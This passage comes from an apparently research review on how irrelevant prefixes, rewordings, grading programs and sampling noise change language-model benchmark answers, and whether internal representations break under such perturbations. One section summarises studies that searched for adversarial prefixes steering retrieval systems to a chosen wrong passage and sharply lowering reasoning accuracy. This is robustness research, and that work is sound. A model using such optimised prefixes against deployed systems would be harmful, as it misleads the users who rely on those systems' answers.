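Liu tested the effect of irrelevant text by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asking for the code. Neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, had almost no effect on four of five small open models. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% accuracy or better with up to 32,000 tokens of it. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across the five models, the share of attention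 left on the correct statement explained 35–58% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability fell, while the length of the text explained at most 8%.

But pseudo-words contain no rival answers, and in texts without a rival code, the attention share explained only 2–10% of the variation. If the same holds for larger models and harder questions, lost attention is unlikely to be the main reason a meaningless prefix changes their answers.

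Length itself might lower accuracy, even when the added tokens don't compete for the model's attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace before a problem, and accuracy fell by as much as 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Mistral-7B. They then placed filler between the two halves of each problem and hid it from attention, leaving only the gap in positions. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, both models lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

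Liu disputes that these experiments isolate the effect of length. Hiding the filler leaves a gap in token positions, a pattern that models do not encounter in training. In the secret-code task, a gap of 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Whitespace also has an effect of its own. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same length of ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so longer prefixes may still harm reasoning through length alone.

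### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Zhang and colleagues designed their July 2026 study to detect gains and losses that cancel out in average accuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral-Large-3, on 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

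Each model answered each question 20 times without a prefix and 20 times with one, and the prefixes came from ten different pseudo-word texts of 10,000 tokens. The share of correct answers in each condition is the question's correctness. If Δᵢ is the correctness of question i with a prefix minus its correctness without one, the two main scores are

instability (INS) = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

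worst-tail degradation (WTD) = −(average of Δᵢ over the K% of questions that lost the most)

Take four questions and let the worst tail be one quarter of them:

| Question | Without prefix | With prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The mean change is 0, so the prefix appears to have no effect when measured by average accuracy. INS is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.2, and WTD is 0.4, the loss on question 1. INS counts gains and losses of the same size equally, while WTD measures only the losses that would matter most to someone relying on the model.

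Both scores would be above zero even if the prefix had no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might score 11 out of 20 without a prefix and 8 out of 20 with one, an apparent loss of 15 points due only to chance. Chance inflates WTD especially, because WTD selects the questions on which chance lowered accuracy most. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 experiments in which the prefix made no difference and subtracted the resulting scores, called the noise floor, from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced INS from 6.7 points to 4.6 (a noise floor of 2.1) and WTD from 36.8 to 26.2 (a noise floor of 10.6).

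The table gives corrected scores in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro INS | MMLU-Pro WTD | GPQA INS | GPQA WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 78.0% both with and without a prefix, even though its accuracy fell by about 20 points on each of the worst-hit questions. At most about a tenth of the test's questions can have lost this much, because a larger share would have produced a higher INS than the study observed.

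To check the correction, the researchers also chose the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the losses on those questions in the other half. WTD on MMLU-Pro was then 12.0 for GPT-5.5, 29.0 for GPT-5.4 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3, close to the values in the table. The order of the models is less certain on other tests. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 had a higher corrected WTD than GPT-5.4 (11.0 against 7.4), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

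WTD also depends on a model's initial accuracy, because accuracy cannot fall on a question that the model never answers correctly. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so its low WTD there (5.4) is not evidence of robustness.

### The kind and length of the text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the pseudo-words with random tokens, random web pages or 20 questions that the model had already answered in the same conversation. All three also produced instability on both datasets examined. The previously answered questions produced the highest INS, perhaps because their format was closest to that of the test question. The different types of text affected some of the same test questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

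A prefix of just ten pseudo-word tokens changed some answers. Longer prefixes generally did more harm, although GPT-5.5's WTD stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000.

The length of the prefix also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Sampling noise can't explain the 0.08, because two random halves of the standard GPT-5.4 experiment on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.73. So a question that looks fragile with a short prefix may look stable with a long one, even in the same model. Anyone comparing flips with internal measurements would need to take both from the same prefix.

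### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason at length before answering are less affected by irrelevant text. Instructing GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. WTD fell less on SimpleQA, from 11.8 to 7.6, possibly because reasoning does not help much with recalling facts. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low also sharply reduced both scores, but raising it from medium to high did not lower WTD further. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

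However, irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems and GPQA questions, and all five models tested wrote shorter reasoning. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b went from 10,762 reasoning tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash also reasoned less, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6%. The largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, came when an unrelated question and answer preceded the problem. The paper examined two models more closely on 30 olympiad problems, and their accuracy fell mainly on the problems of medium and high difficulty.

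Most of the missing text would have come after the model found its first candidate answer. To test whether the prefix suppresses checking, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without the irrelevant text in its context. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 irrelevant tokens and in 21% without them. The prefix also made the model more confident. When asked to rate reasoning it had originally written under the long prefix, the model gave the highest confidence score 85% of the time with the prefix present and 41% without it.

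Restoring the length of the reasoning did not fully restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text. The model then wrote almost as much with 32,000 irrelevant tokens as without them (2,806 tokens against 2,869). But the irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%. This 2.3-point drop was not much smaller than the 3.1-point drop before the training, from 94.5% to 91.4%.

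Shorter reasoning does not explain all of the instability that Zhang and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote slightly more reasoning with the prefix than without it (536 tokens against 486), but it still did much worse on some questions.

### Training can increase instability

Zhang and colleagues found that instability tended to increase during the training of open models, whereas it should decline if it were a sign of poor knowledge. In these tests, they used 1,000-token prefixes and read the probability of the correct letter directly, which avoids sampling noise. In Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints, instability emerged during pretraining as performance improved. It rose again when the developers fine-tuned the model on example responses, although this barely changed its performance, and once more when they trained it on preferences between responses.

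Other models showed the same pattern. Post-training raised the average probability that Gemma 4 12B gave to the correct letter from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised WTD from 24.5 to 40.7. Qwen3.5-9B's WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 with little change in performance.

The training data may also matter. Two models were trained further from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint, one on question-and-answer data and the other on mathematics and code. Their performance was similar (44.9% and 43.1%, respectively), but the first had a WTD of 20.0, compared with 16.1 for the second. With only one model per data mixture, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

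Part of the increase may occur because a trained model gives the correct letter a higher probability to begin with, so that probability has further to fall. A prefix can lower a probability of 0.3 by at most 0.3, but it can lower a probability of 0.95 by nearly 0.95. A higher WTD after training is therefore compatible with better knowledge and doesn't show that the model's internal states have become more fragile.

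### Which questions change?

The changes on MMLU-Pro were uncorrelated between models, which suggests that the flips don't come from badly written or unusually difficult questions that would make any model unsteady. Noise doesn't explain the lack of correlation. When the researchers split each model's runs into random halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at between 0.60 and 0.87, depending on the model, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. In the tests on open models, even the changes for Gemma 4 12B before post-training had a correlation of only 0.01 with those after it.

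Another explanation is that the prefix changes each model's answers on questions it already answered inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues measured this prior uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of runs the model gets right without a prefix. The value is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.05 for one it gets right 95% of the time. They estimated uncertainty and change from separate runs, because chance variation in shared runs would affect both and create a false correlation.

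After this split, prior uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared size of the change. That is modest, but measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with whether the model did better or worse on a question.

Some of this relationship could arise because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 1. If a prefix lowered the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(s/(1 − s)), by 1 on every question, a correctness of 0.50 would fall to 0.27, while 0.95 would fall only to 0.87. The researchers checked this by simulating a uniform shift equal to the average they had observed, which was much smaller than 1. The simulation produced correlations between −0.02 and 0.04, so this effect cannot account for the observed correlation of 0.21.

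One of their examples suggests what happens with a question the model is unsure about. Without a prefix, GPT-5.4 answered "22 / 2 + 9" by first choosing 19, then working out that the sum is 20 and correcting itself. With a prefix, it chose 19 again, wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and did not correct itself. The model can add 11 and 9, but it was close to the wrong answer even without a prefix, which is what one would expect if answers with small margins flip first. In another example, the prefix helped. GPT-5.4 was asked which of ten listed letters was a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z without a prefix and the correct answer, E, after the pseudo-words.

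So the evidence is against some questions being fragile in general. The model's uncertainty before the prefix is added explains only part of the effect, and the rest depends on the particular combination of model, question and prefix. An answer that changes under one prefix is weak evidence that the model represents the question's subject poorly, especially when the same kind of prefix corrects other answers.

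In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose an internal explanation for the improvements. They inserted a long string of slashes before mathematics questions, and all six models they tested scored higher on average. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-32B, which rose from 17.6% to 22.8% on the 2024 AIME. That competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about one and a half more correct answers. The gains depended on the number, type and position of the added tokens.

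In the first layer, the slashes took a little attention away from the question. Because they were all alike, what they added in return pushed the output of attention in roughly one direction. Shi and colleagues write the result as

new output = λ × old output + shift

where λ is a number below 1. The next part of the layer then had fewer activations near zero. When they moved near-zero activations outwards directly, without adding any slashes, accuracy again improved, which supports their account. But they describe a general effect of the added tokens, and it does not explain why one question improves and another gets worse. It does show that a prefix can displace internal states without damaging them.

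### Random and optimised prefixes

None of the prefixes so far were chosen to cause a particular error, but researchers can also search for a prefix that makes a given model fail. In an early example, *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up passages before answering, and searched for short prefixes that would make them retrieve a chosen wrong passage. With five-token prefixes, the wrong passage reached the top ten results in 60–89% of cases for GPT-J-6B and 30–59% for Mistral-7B, depending on the dataset. A simple classifier that used the models' last-layer activations could distinguish these prefixes from harmless ones of the same length, with an AUC of between 0.86 and 1.

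Such results are weak evidence of how a model will respond to ordinary irrelevant text. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token prefixes. If only one in a billion caused an error, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly contain none, but a search would have more than 10 trillion to find. The model would look robust in the sample and fragile in the search, and both results would be correct. A random sample estimates the typical effect of a prefix, while a search looks for the worst effect, and its result depends on how extensively the researchers search.

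In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with latent reasoning models, which carry it in a few hidden vectors. They used both optimised prefixes and a fixed set of irrelevant sentences containing numbers. Five-token optimised prefixes lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 25.3%. The accuracy of CODI, a latent reasoning model built on Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. With the fixed set, they counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly after every sentence. This score is therefore also a worst case, although they call it average robustness, and adding more sentences can lower the score but not raise it.

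Optimised prefixes can also weaken the main advantage of a prefix test. About 70% of those that worked against CODI contained numbers, and a number placed directly before a mathematics problem may look like part of the problem. Random pseudo-words are much less likely to be mistaken for part of it.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the optimised prefixes lowered accuracy by changing the models' latent reasoning. They gave each model the perturbed question but replaced its latent reasoning vectors with those from the original question. This raised the accuracy of a model called CoLaR from 0% to 25.3%, close to its original 27.3%. It raised the accuracy of another model, RoT, only from 0.7% to 1.0%, far below its original 24.3%. The prefixes therefore lowered CoLaR's accuracy mostly by changing its reasoning vectors, but almost all of RoT's loss had some other cause.

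## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the test itself?

A brittleness score counts every change in the recorded result as a flip. The change may come from the grading program, random sampling or a rewritten prompt that changed the task, and none of these is evidence about the model's internal representations. Even a real change of answer may mean only that the question was near the limit of the model's ability.

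### Marking the answer

Most tests mark answers with a simple program, which may search the response for an option letter or compare its words with a reference answer. In likelihood scoring, the model writes no answer, and the program picks the option the model gives the highest probability. When a new prompt changes the form of an answer but not its content, the program may wrongly record a different answer.

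*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a program that looked for a capital letter standing alone, so it recorded a response beginning with "I can determine that" as option I.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a larger error in its own tests of five small models on ARC-Challenge. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program gave credit only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter, but the models put the letter inside a sentence. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%.

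In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the same responses from one model scored 0.3% under an exact-match rule and 80.0% under a prefix-match rule. Switching from likelihood scoring to marking written answers lowered Gemma-4's score from 86.6% to 45.7% but raised Qwen3.6's from 59.2% to 85.9%. These are extreme cases. Among the affected models, the median gap was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 2.8 points between likelihood scoring and written answers.

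### Flaw or artifact?

*Flaw or Artifact?* examines whether marking errors explain prompt sensitivity more generally. It tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. It marked the answers first with the usual simple methods and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

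The difference was sometimes very large. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. One template included the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A scorer that compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token after that prompt is comparing continuations that violate that instruction.

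The first two columns of numbers in the table are average Spearman correlations between model rankings under different templates. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, simple marking | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions right under some templates and wrong under others |
|---|---|---|---|
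| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 12% |

On MATH, the simple method was a program that could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, so good marking doesn't always require a language model. Marking also matters for the older Llama-2-7B, whose standard deviation across paraphrased prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge did the marking. It may therefore account for some of the very large spreads that earlier studies reported for Llama 2.

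The study concludes that prompt sensitivity may be mostly an artifact of evaluation. That is fair for average accuracy and, on most of the benchmarks, for rankings, but the last column is evidence against extending it to individual answers. Over all six benchmarks, 27% of questions changed between right and wrong when people marked the answers, but average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. These remaining flips are the ones to study for a link with internal states, since a faulty extraction program can't have caused them. On MATH, however, the templates also used different worked examples, so the 32% doesn't come from wording alone.

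A language model that marks answers may also be sensitive to its own instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up this question in response to *Flaw or Artifact?* and tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item under two instructions with the same meaning, and received each instruction twice. The cost of rewording is then

cost = agreement between repeats of one instruction − agreement between the two instructions

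The average loss was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages.

These results don't overturn the earlier ones. *Flaw or Artifact?* kept the judge's instructions fixed within each benchmark, so sensitivity to those instructions could not create differences between templates. Its judge also had the easier task of comparing an answer with a key. The judge's marks had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 with the majority of human annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

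Two other studies also suggest that some sensitivity remains under better testing. *Same Question, Different Answers* found substantial inconsistency in 13 models on four datasets, with random sampling turned off and strict checks that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from a short text lowered accuracy for all five models on two classification tasks, by 6 to 47 points, but had little effect on longer reasoning questions. They suggest that the changed prompt may leave it unclear whether to classify the short text or continue it, but they did not test this. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% when sorting news into four topics. Because that is close to guessing, it is more likely that the model misinterpreted the task than that it failed to recognise the topics.

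### The same prompt can give different answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement between judgments could come from this randomness alone. Five models were given the same grading prompt five times. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several ratings after correcting for chance, was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Rewording the prompt with the temperature near zero gave an average kappa of 0.40 across eight grading tasks, so sampling at 0.7 lowered agreement about as much as rewording did.

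Sampling noise is also greater in weaker models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each question from the US law school admission test five times. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89–97% of questions, while small models did so on 35–45%. If researchers run each version of a prompt once with sampling on, weaker models will therefore look more brittle even if the wording has no effect.

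Subtracting a noise floor helps, but it can fail when the noise is large. In the coherence task that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, agreement between the two instructions was similar for two judges, at 66.8% for Llama-3-8B and 62.8% for one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Llama's agreement between repeats was 100%, so rewording lowered it by 33.2 points. DeepSeek's was only 63.0%, so the drop was 0.2 points. That small drop doesn't show that DeepSeek was robust to rewording, because its agreement was already so low that rewording could not lower it much further. The researchers therefore do not interpret the drop when agreement between repeats is below 90%.

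A perturbation whose effect clearly exceeds sampling noise may still affect the model no differently than an ordinary paraphrase would. *Compared to What?* (2026) found this for some changes to medical prompts.

Turning sampling off avoids most of this noise, but the variation that remains can still come from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested models without sampling, and almost all of Gemma-2's variation in accuracy on ARC-Challenge disappeared when the marking changed. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) is therefore not justified in inferring that any variation left across paraphrases "lives in the model's internal pathways".

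### Did the rewrite ask the same question?

Some rewrites change the task by mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one factuality template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. Smaller changes in meaning are harder to notice. Subasic and colleagues treated "Is the response understandable?" as equivalent to asking whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", but a careful reader could answer yes to the first question and no to the second if the response was understandable but not easy.

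Subasic and colleagues checked their rewrites with automatic similarity scores, which averaged 0.93 out of 1, and with human annotators, who gave pairs of prompts an average of 76 out of 100 for whether they required the same task. But the automatic scores barely predicted which rewrites would produce consistent judgments (the correlation was −0.11), so a high similarity score is poor evidence that a rewrite was harmless.

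A more direct check is to give people the same rewritten prompts as the models. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared five open models with paid annotators at rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Each task had ten prompts. Ten people annotated each text under each prompt, and the models gave 100 sampled answers in each case. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task.

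Li and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each altered prompt moved the distribution of answers from the one under the original prompt. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This difference doesn't establish that people are more brittle, because their distributions came from ten answers rather than 100, and the extra noise raises the divergence. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, which suggests that models' answers depended more on the particular change. However, six of the altered prompts in each task were chosen because they had caused especially large, medium or small changes in the models' answers, which would widen the spread for models.

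Statistical tests on the human answers avoid comparing samples of different sizes. In the offensiveness task, people's answers shifted significantly when the instructions reversed the order of the labels, used a seven-point scale, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. Capital letters and typos in the labels had no significant effect. In the emotion task, however, typos in the labels and a request to be careful did shift the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that people are more resistant than models to typos and reversed labels, though each shifted people's answers in one of the tasks.

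The gap was larger in the study by Subasic and colleagues. Ten human annotators who rated answers under the reworded grading instructions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, twice the models' average of 0.40. But some models matched or exceeded the human figure when the criteria were concrete. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 when it graded responses against a known correct answer.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey researchers pilot-test their questions because they have long known that equivalent wordings can produce different answers. They don't usually conclude that a respondent swayed by the order of the labels has no stable idea of what is offensive. We should be equally cautious about models, at least on subjective tasks. Sensitivity is easier to call a defect when a change to the prompt doesn't affect competent people's answers, and easiest when the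 question has a definite answer. These human studies provide little evidence about factual or mathematical questions, on which people might be much steadier.

### Do models become steadier as they become more accurate?

When a model is nearly split between two answers, even a harmless change to the prompt may change which one it gives. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two versions of a judge model's instructions on ten questions and found that the second version added inconsistency mainly on questions that were already borderline. A test with more borderline questions will therefore tend to produce more changed answers, whatever the model.

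In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that how well a model can do a task largely determines how consistently it answers. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, from the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) to GPQA, with 100 questions from each. Every question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong.

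Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across model-dataset pairs. On IMDB, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency was 81–94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency rises naturally as models saturate a benchmark, and that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring it separately.

The link is partly arithmetic, because a model that is almost always right can rarely switch between right and wrong answers. The total variance of right-or-wrong results falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.029 at 97%. But the strict measure of consistency can still vary widely at high accuracy. With 100 questions and 24 configurations, 97% accuracy means 72 wrong answers out of 2,400. Consistency would be 28% if each wrong answer fell on a different question, but 100% if they all fell on the same three questions and the model gave the same wrong answer to each one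 every time.

To rule out a trivial explanation, the researchers compared the models with a random baseline in which every answer has the same independent chance of being correct. At 97% accuracy, this baseline predicts a consistency of 0.97²⁴, or 48%, and the models did much better. However, the baseline treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model always answers 94 of the 100 questions correctly and guesses between two options on the other six. Its accuracy will be about 97% and its consistency about 94%, near the top of the range observed on IMDB. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors cluster on certain questions, as you would expect if some questions are harder than others. Sampling may also add to the link between accuracy and consistency, since the configurations included temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6.

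A model can also get a high robustness score by failing consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, whose robustness score depends on how much each question's score varies. On its financial questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness. The correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.11 across all 14 models, but 0.61 without Llama-3.1-8B.

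The 92.4% figure combines very different datasets, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, so it is better evidence that consistency depends on the task than that equally accurate models are equally consistent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. An internal measure of fragility would be most useful if it could explain differences like this, which accuracy can't.

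Accuracy could account for much of an apparent link between sensitivity and internal fragility. Suppose that a measure of internal fragility has a correlation of −0.6 with accuracy, and that sensitivity has a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy, as Lu and colleagues found. Sensitivity and fragility would then have a correlation of −0.88 × −0.6 ≈ 0.53 even if accuracy were their only link. This correlation would look like good evidence that brittle models have fragile internals if a study reported it alone.

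### How noise and small samples hide a real link

Noise can also make a real link look weak. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than random error. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how low reliability shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

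Independent random errors lower the expected correlation between two scores because they increase the variance of each score without making the scores vary together. If prompt sensitivity and internal fragility have a true correlation of 0.6, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the runs in half and correlating the two halves. If the correlation is r, the reliability of all the runs together is 2r/(1 + r). For the prefix experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this gives a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.93. If reliability is 0.5, tripling the number of comparable prompts would raise it to 0.75, and would raise the expected correlation in the example from 0.33 to 0.40.

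The number of models matters even more in most comparisons. The table shows how large a correlation must be, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Number of models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

With six models and an expected correlation of 0.33, a study would reach significance only about one time in ten. It would need about 70 models to have an 80% chance. If the scores were perfectly reliable, the full correlation of 0.6 would be visible and about 20 models would be enough. A null result from six models is therefore weak evidence against a link. A significant result from six models would require a correlation of at least 0.81, which would greatly overstate the expected 0.33.

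Karmakar and Chatterjee compared size and brittleness across ten models. The correlation between a model's size and its spread in accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and none of the correlations was significant. This supports their advice not to use size as a substitute for measuring brittleness. But a correlation of 0.47 from ten models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.85, so a strong relationship remains possible. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe results that are too imprecise to detect the effect they estimate as "uninformative rather than null", which applied to 36 of their 87 usable results for individual judges and tasks.

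Models are also not independent of each other. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Accounting for this made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times larger, as if there were only about 40–50% as many independent judges. The average loss from rewording clearly exceeded the paper's 2-point threshold on all four tasks before this correction, but on only two after it.

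Comparing questions within one model avoids the shortage of models. With 500 questions, a correlation of only 0.09 is statistically significant. But each question's score is then based on only a few prompts, so it may be quite unreliable, and a modest correlation with an internal measurement could mean that the true correlation is much stronger.

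## Do a model's internal representations of facts break under the same changes?

Haller and colleagues perturbed true and false statements and measured how well a model's hidden states still separated the two. If the typos and rewordings that lower test scores also weaken this separation, poor internal representations could be making the answers brittle.

### How the test works

The study covers ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its statements come from four datasets. True-False contains short, simple claims about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, contain questions that often need some reasoning. The researchers turned these into statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers, then labelled each pair true or false.

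They then made several versions of each dataset:

- Typos make one to five random character edits in each statement.
- Punctuation noise inserts a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- "Yoda" word order rearranges the clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Machine translation turns the statement into French or Spanish.
- Negation reverses the statement's truth, and the label changes with it. It is therefore not strictly a prompt perturbation.

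For each version, the researchers scored the separation in three ways. A linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network that can also learn curved boundaries) read the hidden state of the statement's final token. The third score, P(True), comes from the model's output. The model sees six worked examples, followed by the statement and a question about whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is then

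P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For each score, the researchers plotted the AUC of each version against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. They used the slope to measure robustness. A flat line means that the separation does not weaken as perplexity rises.

Haller and colleagues used the public training data of the OLMo models to check that perplexity reflects how unfamiliar a text is. Across 12 versions of True-False, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in that data, so it is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity.

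Earlier studies usually trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, which makes a failure hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If Yoda word order moved this difference to the second number, a probe trained on ordinary statements would have an AUC of 0.5 on the Yoda statements, while a probe trained on Yoda statements would have an AUC of 1, because the true and false statements would still be perfectly separate. Haller and colleagues therefore trained and tested new probes on each version, so that a fall in AUC would be evidence about the hidden states and not just about the probe.

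### Separation falls as the text becomes less familiar

On the original True-False statements, all three scores had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all three fell as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The non-linear probe also had negative slopes on TruthfulQA (−0.46), OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76).

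The table gives the slopes for all ten models on two of the datasets. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model | True-False, non-linear probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, non-linear probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
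| OLMo-7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
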